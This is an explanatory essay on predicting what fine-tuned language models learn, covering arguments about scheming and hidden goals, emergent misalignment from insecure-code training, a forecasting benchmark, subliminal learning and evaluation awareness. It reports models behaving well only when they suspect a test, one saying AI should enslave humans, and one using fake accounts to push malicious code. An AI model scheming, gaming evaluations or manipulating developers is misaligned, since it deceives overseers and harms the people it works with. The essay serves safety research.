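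In principle, someone could test the frequency argument on a particular model with a neural tangent kernel calculated from its pretrained weights. If the difference between test and deployment lies mostly along eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues, fine-tuning could quickly learn a switch based on it. If it lies mostly along those with small eigenvalues, the preference that Belrose and Pope describe would provide some protection against the switch. The result would hold only for lazy training, and it would show how easily the model could learn the switch, not whether training would reward it for doing so.

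### The route through training, and the characters in the data

Simplicity arguments usually compare finished models. Hubinger also considers the path training takes, because the 100 copies of BERT showed that identical models can end up with different rules. He imagines a model that understands its training but pursues a crude substitute for the intended goal, such as getting gold coins in the current episode. Gradient descent could gradually correct this goal, or it could extend the goal from coins in this episode to coins forever. With the extended goal, the model would do whatever its trainers rewarded so that it could get more coins later. Hubinger thinks extending the goal is a smaller change and improves performance faster.

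Carlsmith takes this argument seriously but doubts that gradient descent could find the change, because each small step would have to improve performance, and a slightly longer-term goal might not. Early training also rewards models for doing the task without scheming, so it may leave them closer to the intended goal than to a schemer's. If a model's goals are a tangle of habits instead of a single replaceable part, turning it into a schemer would be even harder.

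In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris explained AI motivations mainly in terms of selection. They expect training to strengthen a motivation when the behavior it causes leads training to strengthen it. This rules out goals that lead to poor performance, however simple they are. Wanting the intended result, wanting reward for its own sake, and scheming can all lead to the same behavior in training, so which of them a model ends up with still depends on an inductive bias.

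According to Anthropic's persona selection model, published in 2026, a language model learns during pretraining to imitate the many characters in its training text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this account, the relevant prior is over characters instead of short programs. Almost nobody in human writing wants to maximize hydrogen, so that goal would be unlikely even if it took very few bits to specify. Characters who hide their motives are common in fiction and history, so the account doesn't rule out scheming, but it suggests that a schemer's motives would resemble human ones.

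The persona account is easier to turn into forecasts, because researchers can study the text and question the pretrained model before further training. It should be most reliable when later training is short compared with pretraining. Long reinforcement learning on tasks that no human character has done could build habits that don't come from any character, and selection would then matter more.

Belrose and Pope defend the related view that a goal is a convenient description of patterns in behavior, and that we should predict an AI's goals from the behavior in its training data. They admit that this leaves open which patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations when the data contain conflicting ones, which is the same difficulty as with the coin and the wall.

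### How complex is a goal?

The evidence that networks are biased toward simple functions comes mainly from small cases, where researchers could list a network's answers and compress the list to measure its simplicity. Nobody can do this for a large model's goal, because the goal affects behavior in more situations than anyone could list. Compressing only the answers given in training wouldn't distinguish a perfect schemer from a model with the intended goal, because both give the same answers there.

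Many different functions can have the same goal. For example, two chess programs can both aim to win and still play different moves. To find the probability of a goal, one would have to decide which functions have it and then add up their probabilities.

Langosco and colleagues formalized that decision. They compare the hypothesis that a system is pursuing some goal with the hypothesis that it is following fixed responses, and then infer the goal:

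P(goal | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | goal) · P(goal)

They could calculate this in a small grid world where each square was a possible goal. A policy that headed for the wrong square had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and one that got stuck had a probability of 0.07. They say that for larger systems the calculation quickly becomes intractable and a useful P(goal) is hard to define. But the simplicity argument is supposed to provide a probability for each goal, so it can't take one from this definition.

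The complexity that matters for a pretrained model is conditional, meaning how much must be added to the model's existing knowledge to specify a goal. Similarly, writing out a novel takes a million letters, but in a library that owns the book, a shelf number is enough to identify it. Carlsmith's figure of 50 weights is an estimate of the most that specifying a goal would add. Nobody has measured the actual amount for any goal in any large model, or shown that training would prefer a goal that requires less.

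That preference is itself doubtful. Carlsmith points out that a bias toward simple functions may be useful because patterns in the world tend to be simple. Simple rules will then often give correct predictions. Goals are not correct or incorrect in the way predictions are, so the usual explanation of why networks favor simple functions applies less readily to them.

Hermann and colleagues' comparison of shape and texture suggests a more modest measurement. Researchers could fine-tune copies of one pretrained model toward each of two goals and count how many examples each goal required. They would have to check the result where the two goals lead to different behavior, which is difficult if one goal gives the model a reason to hide that goal. Even a clear difference would show only which goal is easier to teach with unambiguous examples, and a model may still learn the other goal when the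 examples fit both. CoinRun networks, for example, learned to go after the coin once 2% of the levels required it, but learned to run right when no levels did.

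## How well have forecasts of a trained model's behaviour done?

Researchers now test forecasts about large language models mainly on fine-tuning, which takes far less computation than pretraining and so can be repeated many times. Most of these forecasts concern unwanted behaviour, and much of the interest in them began with one unexpected finding.

### A narrow flaw that spread

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to write computer code with security holes. The original model rarely wrote such code, but the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time. According to a Nature Asia press notice, *人工知能*, the fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful ones or ones its developers did not want, about 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code. The original model never did. When asked for philosophical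 thoughts, the fine-tuned model sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment and found it in several models.

The training examples fit both "write insecure code" and "behave badly whatever the subject", but someone who had read them would probably have expected a model that writes bad code and is otherwise unchanged. Soligo and colleagues later found that training reaches the broad solution more efficiently than the narrow one, and that the broad one is more stable (recounted in Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*). A forecaster needs to know about this kind of inductive bias, but researchers measured it only after they had seen the result. Others think the bad behaviour spreads because fine-tuning makes the model more likely to adopt the persona of a badly behaved character. The English notice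 from Nature Asia still describes the mechanism as unclear.

The visible quality of a dataset is also an unreliable guide to how a model trained on it will behave. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers posted on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but both sets made the models misaligned across unrelated questions.

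### Five thousand forecasting questions

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of over 5,000 forecasting questions. They cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, which are types of unwanted behaviour such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy). For each question, the forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure mode more common.

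Ten of the datasets each contain examples of one fault in one field, such as business advice that flatters the user or financial forecasts that hide their uncertainty. The group kept only examples that an AI safety monitor would not flag. Six more contain ordinary questions with correct answers, on subjects like astronomy and law. The other 16 come from two public collections of instructions and conversations. In most of these, the group mixed in faulty examples, which made up 10% to 50% of the data.

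To measure a failure mode, the group asked each model 200 multiple-choice questions, 20 times each, and counted how often it chose the one misaligned answer. Any fine-tuning shifts this rate a little, so the group also measured how much each model drifted after training on the six harmless datasets. An increase counts as a "yes" only if it is statistically significant and larger than

average drift + K × (standard deviation of the drift)

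where the group chose K for each model so that harmless data would rarely produce a false alarm. For example, if the average drift is 0.5 percentage points, its standard deviation is 0.3 and K is 2, the rate must rise by more than 1.1 points.

Chen and colleagues designed their test to resemble the position of a developer who has only weaker models to learn from. They fitted their forecasting system to results from the 12 weaker models on 20 datasets. They then tested it on the five strongest models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with nine datasets not used in the fitting. Of the 426 test questions, 95 had the answer "yes".

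Their main score, AUROC, is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen "yes" case than to a randomly chosen "no" case. Suppose two "yes" cases got forecasts of 70% and 30%, and three "no" cases got 50%, 20% and 10%. The "yes" case has the higher forecast in five of the six yes-no pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

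### Four signals

The system combines four numbers, all of them available before the model trains on the new data:

- the base rate r, which is how often the failure mode appeared in the earlier fine-tuning runs
- the coherence c, which is how consistently the dataset pushes toward this failure mode
- the breadth m, which is the dataset's highest coherence score for any failure mode
- the susceptibility s, which is how often the model already chooses the misaligned answer

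An AI auditor searches the 1,000 training examples, reads 100 to 200 of them and writes a short report. A second AI model uses the report to give the dataset a coherence score for each failure mode. The breadth score is included because emergent misalignment spreads across subjects, so data that push strongly toward one fault may also produce others.

A logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, turns the signals into a probability p:

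ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.97 + 0.96r − 0.50c + 2.40m − 0.19s

Each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average. If all four are average, p is 12%. If a dataset is one standard deviation above average in both coherence and breadth, p rises to 48%. If the failure mode is also one standard deviation more common than average, p is 71%. The negative weight on coherence is not meaningful on its own because coherence and breadth are almost perfectly correlated in these data (0.97). The system does equally well without the coherence term.

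| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Four signals, combined by the formula | 0.801 |
| Four signals, given to the language model GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.785 |
| Leading language models, also told how weaker models had turned out on the same data | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Base rate of the failure mode alone | 0.713 |
| Language model fine-tuned to make these forecasts | 0.682 |
| Leading language models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
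| Each model forecasting its own behavior | 0.448 |

The models' forecasts about themselves were worse than chance. But the five models tested were also weaker than the others that made forecasts, and might have been poor at any forecasting task, so this result doesn't prove that they lack insight into their own training.

The baseline here is the base rate, which reflects only how often each fault appears and uses no information about the dataset or the model. It still did better than every leading model that was asked directly. But for a given failure mode, it assigns every dataset the same probability, so it can't help a developer choose between two datasets. When Chen and colleagues compared cases within one failure mode, the base rate scored 0.500 and the full system scored 0.792, which shows that reading the data adds information.

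The system's probabilities also had a better Brier score than a constant guess. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so lower is better. The system scored 0.134. Always answering 22%, the true share of "yes" cases, would score about 0.17. On a version of the test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases, the system was right 69.7% of the time. Its AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 over 200 random splits, depending on which models and datasets the group held out.

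### How much depends on the model

The system forecasts the effect of a dataset much better than it distinguishes between models. Base rate, coherence and breadth are the same for every model, so forecasts for two models trained on the same data can differ only because of their susceptibility scores. Susceptibility alone had an AUROC of 0.410, which is below chance partly because the benchmark measures the increase in misaligned answers, and a model that already chooses many of them has less room for an increase. Chen and colleagues accept that their system mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is.

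They also measured how much of the variation in outcomes each factor could explain. They averaged the results by failure mode, then by dataset and then by model, and at each step calculated how much closer the averages came to the actual outcomes.

| Factor | Share of the variation |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | 0.08 |
| Dataset | 0.33 |
| Model | 0.19 |
| Combinations of model and dataset, and noise | 0.40 |

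The 0.19 attributed to "model" covers every difference between the models before the new fine-tuning, so architecture could account for nearly all of it or almost none. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1, for example, come from different companies and differ in size, pretraining text, safety training and possibly details of their design. OpenAI has not published the architecture of the five models it contributed.

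Some of the 0.40 could also come from architecture, if bad financial advice corrupted one design more easily and bad code another. That figure also includes errors in the yes-or-no labels and chance differences between runs, like those among the 100 copies of BERT. The first three shares are upper estimates, because the group calculated the averages from the same outcomes they were meant to explain. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would have to pretrain several designs of equal size on the same text with the same recipe, then fine-tune them all on the same flawed datasets.

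### From multiple choice to conversation

Every dataset in the benchmark had about 1,000 examples, and all the training was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Large developers also use reinforcement learning and far more data, and nobody has tested the system on either. In 15% of the "yes" cases from data that were not deliberately harmless, the increase was less than one percentage point. Requiring an increase of at least two points raised the AUROC to 0.828, so these small increases did not inflate the result.

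In a harder test, Chen and colleagues tried to use the forecasts to prevent the misbehavior. They took 1,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat, one of the two public collections, had an AI classifier delete the 244 that seemed most responsible for the predicted failures, and trained models on the rest. For a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, this reduced the average increase in misaligned answers from 2.05 percentage points to 0.92, while deleting 244 conversations at random raised it to 4.08. For GPT-4.1, the increase was smaller after random deletion (0.73 points) than after deletion guided by the forecasts (1.17 points).

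The researchers also had another AI model hold conversations of up to 30 turns with versions of GPT-4.1 and rate how concerning their behavior was from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 2.82, the model trained on all 1,000 conversations averaged 2.95, and the model trained on the filtered set averaged 2.91. The difference between the last two was too small to distinguish from zero. The unfiltered data had done little harm, so this was a weak test of the filter, and it remains unclear whether a forecast about multiple-choice answers applies to long conversations.

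### Forecasts from a model's internal activity

An auditor that reads only the text can't tell how a particular model will process it. The method in *From Data to Behavior* instead adjusts the model's own activity on test questions:

new activity = ordinary activity + strength × average activity on the data

The researchers tested this on data that would give a model an odd preference, such as for pandas, without ever mentioning the preferred thing. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, named that thing as a favorite.

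| Preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Two of the four forecasts were close. The Reagan forecast had the right direction but missed most of the change. The method also forecast an increase in the preference for New York, which instead fell. Training on ordinary data also cut that preference, to 0.8%, so the drop seems to come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the biased examples. Because the method forecast an increase in all four cases, always guessing an increase would have predicted the direction just as well.

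Another problem is that the researchers tried strength settings from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, so they did not fix the forecasts in advance. In a separate test with four of the Reagan examples, the forecast rose from 15.6% at a strength of 1 to 17.6% at 2, then fell to 0% at 3 because the model had begun to produce nonsense. The method is faster than training, taking about 450 seconds rather than 1,700 to 2,500, but it needs access to a model's internal activity, which developers of closed models don't provide.

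Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, look for the concepts a model would learn from preference data, which are pairs of answers with one marked as better. An interpretability tool called a sparse autoencoder splits the model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. A statistical test then finds the features that differ between the preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answers are more cheerful, for instance, the model may learn to be cheerful even though nobody meant to reward that.

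The theory behind this gives the best possible result of such training as

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behavior. Suppose cheerful answers earn 1 more than plain ones and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of a cheerful answer by e², or about 7.4. A model that was cheerful 10% of the time becomes cheerful 45% of the time, but one that was cheerful 0.1% of the time reaches only 0.7%. The same data can therefore change one model a lot and another hardly at all, which is one way to get the large combined effect of model and dataset that Chen and colleagues found.

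Bhalla and colleagues used the method on Dolci, a public preference dataset, and found that training on it made a model easier to trick into giving unsafe answers. They also planted traits such as overconfidence in 5% of the training data and then reduced them, for example by subtracting a score for the trait from the reward. This is good evidence that developers can control what a model learns once they know which trait to look for, but weaker evidence about forecasting, because the researchers knew what they had planted. The method also lists suspicious concepts without giving probabilities, so its output is harder to score than the forecasts in Chen and colleagues' benchmark.

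Zhang and colleagues studied what affects the severity of emergent misalignment. In most of their runs, misalignment increased as the loss on the narrow training data fell. They tried several step-size schedules, hoping to find a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well without the broad misbehaviour, but the choice of schedule made no meaningful difference. This is consistent with the idea that training reaches the broad solution more easily than the narrow one, although they tried the schedules on only one model and dataset.

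The researchers then tested whether the network's state before fine-tuning could predict which test questions it would answer badly afterwards. A statistical model based on the network's internal activity for each question accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in later scores. Fitting it required the fine-tuned network's scores on other questions, so this method extends partial results rather than forecasting behaviour before fine-tuning. A simpler predictor, the pretrained network's own score on the same question, had an average correlation of 0.30 with the score after fine-tuning, which accounts for only about 9% of the variation. Earlier training clearly affects the later scores, but so do the narrow fine-tuning data, since different datasets led to different scores on the same questions.

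### A trait hidden in numbers

Sometimes reading the training data doesn't help predict a model's behaviour. Alex Cloud and colleagues described such a case in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. They told one language model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the student sometimes picked up the preference for cats, and answered "Purrfect!" when asked about its favourite animal.

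The trait passes between models that share a starting point. The linear approximation behind the neural tangent kernel suggests why. Suppose the teacher has the student's initial weights plus a small change δ that makes it like cats. On any input x, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about ∇f(x) · δ. A gradient step that reduces this difference moves the student's weights by

η (∇f(x) · δ) ∇f(x)

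The step moves the student along δ by an amount proportional to (∇f(x) · δ)². A square can't be negative, so the step brings the student closer to the teacher or leaves it equally far away, whether x is about cats or numbers. If the student starts from different weights, its slopes differ from the teacher's, the product is no longer a square, and the step can move the student toward the teacher or away from it. The argument fits the cat experiment only loosely, because a prompt gave that teacher its trait without changing its weights.

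This is one of the clearest cases where a forecaster has to know the initial weights. Two models with the same architecture but different pretrained weights could learn different things from the same list of numbers, and an auditor who read the list would find nothing wrong with it. The training method may matter as well. *From Data to Behavior* describes subliminal effects as largely independent of architecture and optimization, but the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes them to LoRA. This form of fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The experiments with pandas and Reagan all used LoRA, so if that explanation is right, full fine-tuning on the same data might give different results.

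### Scoring a forecast about objectives

All these forecasts concern what a model does on a test. To score a forecast about its learned objective, researchers have to determine what that objective is after training. In CoinRun, they could do this by moving the coin. Nobody has an equally simple test for a large language model, and a model's choice of a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question does not establish that seeking power is its objective.

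Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the evidence is still indirect. It concludes that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that is present throughout their behavior and has gone unnoticed. It gives four arguments for this, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way the company trained these particular models, and tests of the finished models. The argument from the training process is the closest to a forecast, and the report concludes from it only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". The four arguments together can justify more confidence than any one of them, but less so if they share a weakness. For example, if earlier models also hid their objectives from tests, the first and last arguments would both be weaker.

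METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agree, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, which is no evidence about the models' objectives. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing. If a forecaster had predicted that these models would have a safe objective, neither the report nor the review could have shown that the prediction was right.

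Forecasts are even harder to score when a model suspects it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute, which examines new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. At that rate, if a model with a harmful objective behaved well whenever it had this suspicion, only 40 of every 1,000 test cases could reveal the objective. The real loss of information may be much smaller, because a model can consider the possibility without changing what it does, but we can't tell how much smaller from good behavior in the tests.

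During an AISI test in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to accept malicious code. Newer Claude models behaved better in the same kind of test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models noticing the test. The first explanation would support a forecast that the new training would give the models a safer objective, but the second would leave that forecast untested.
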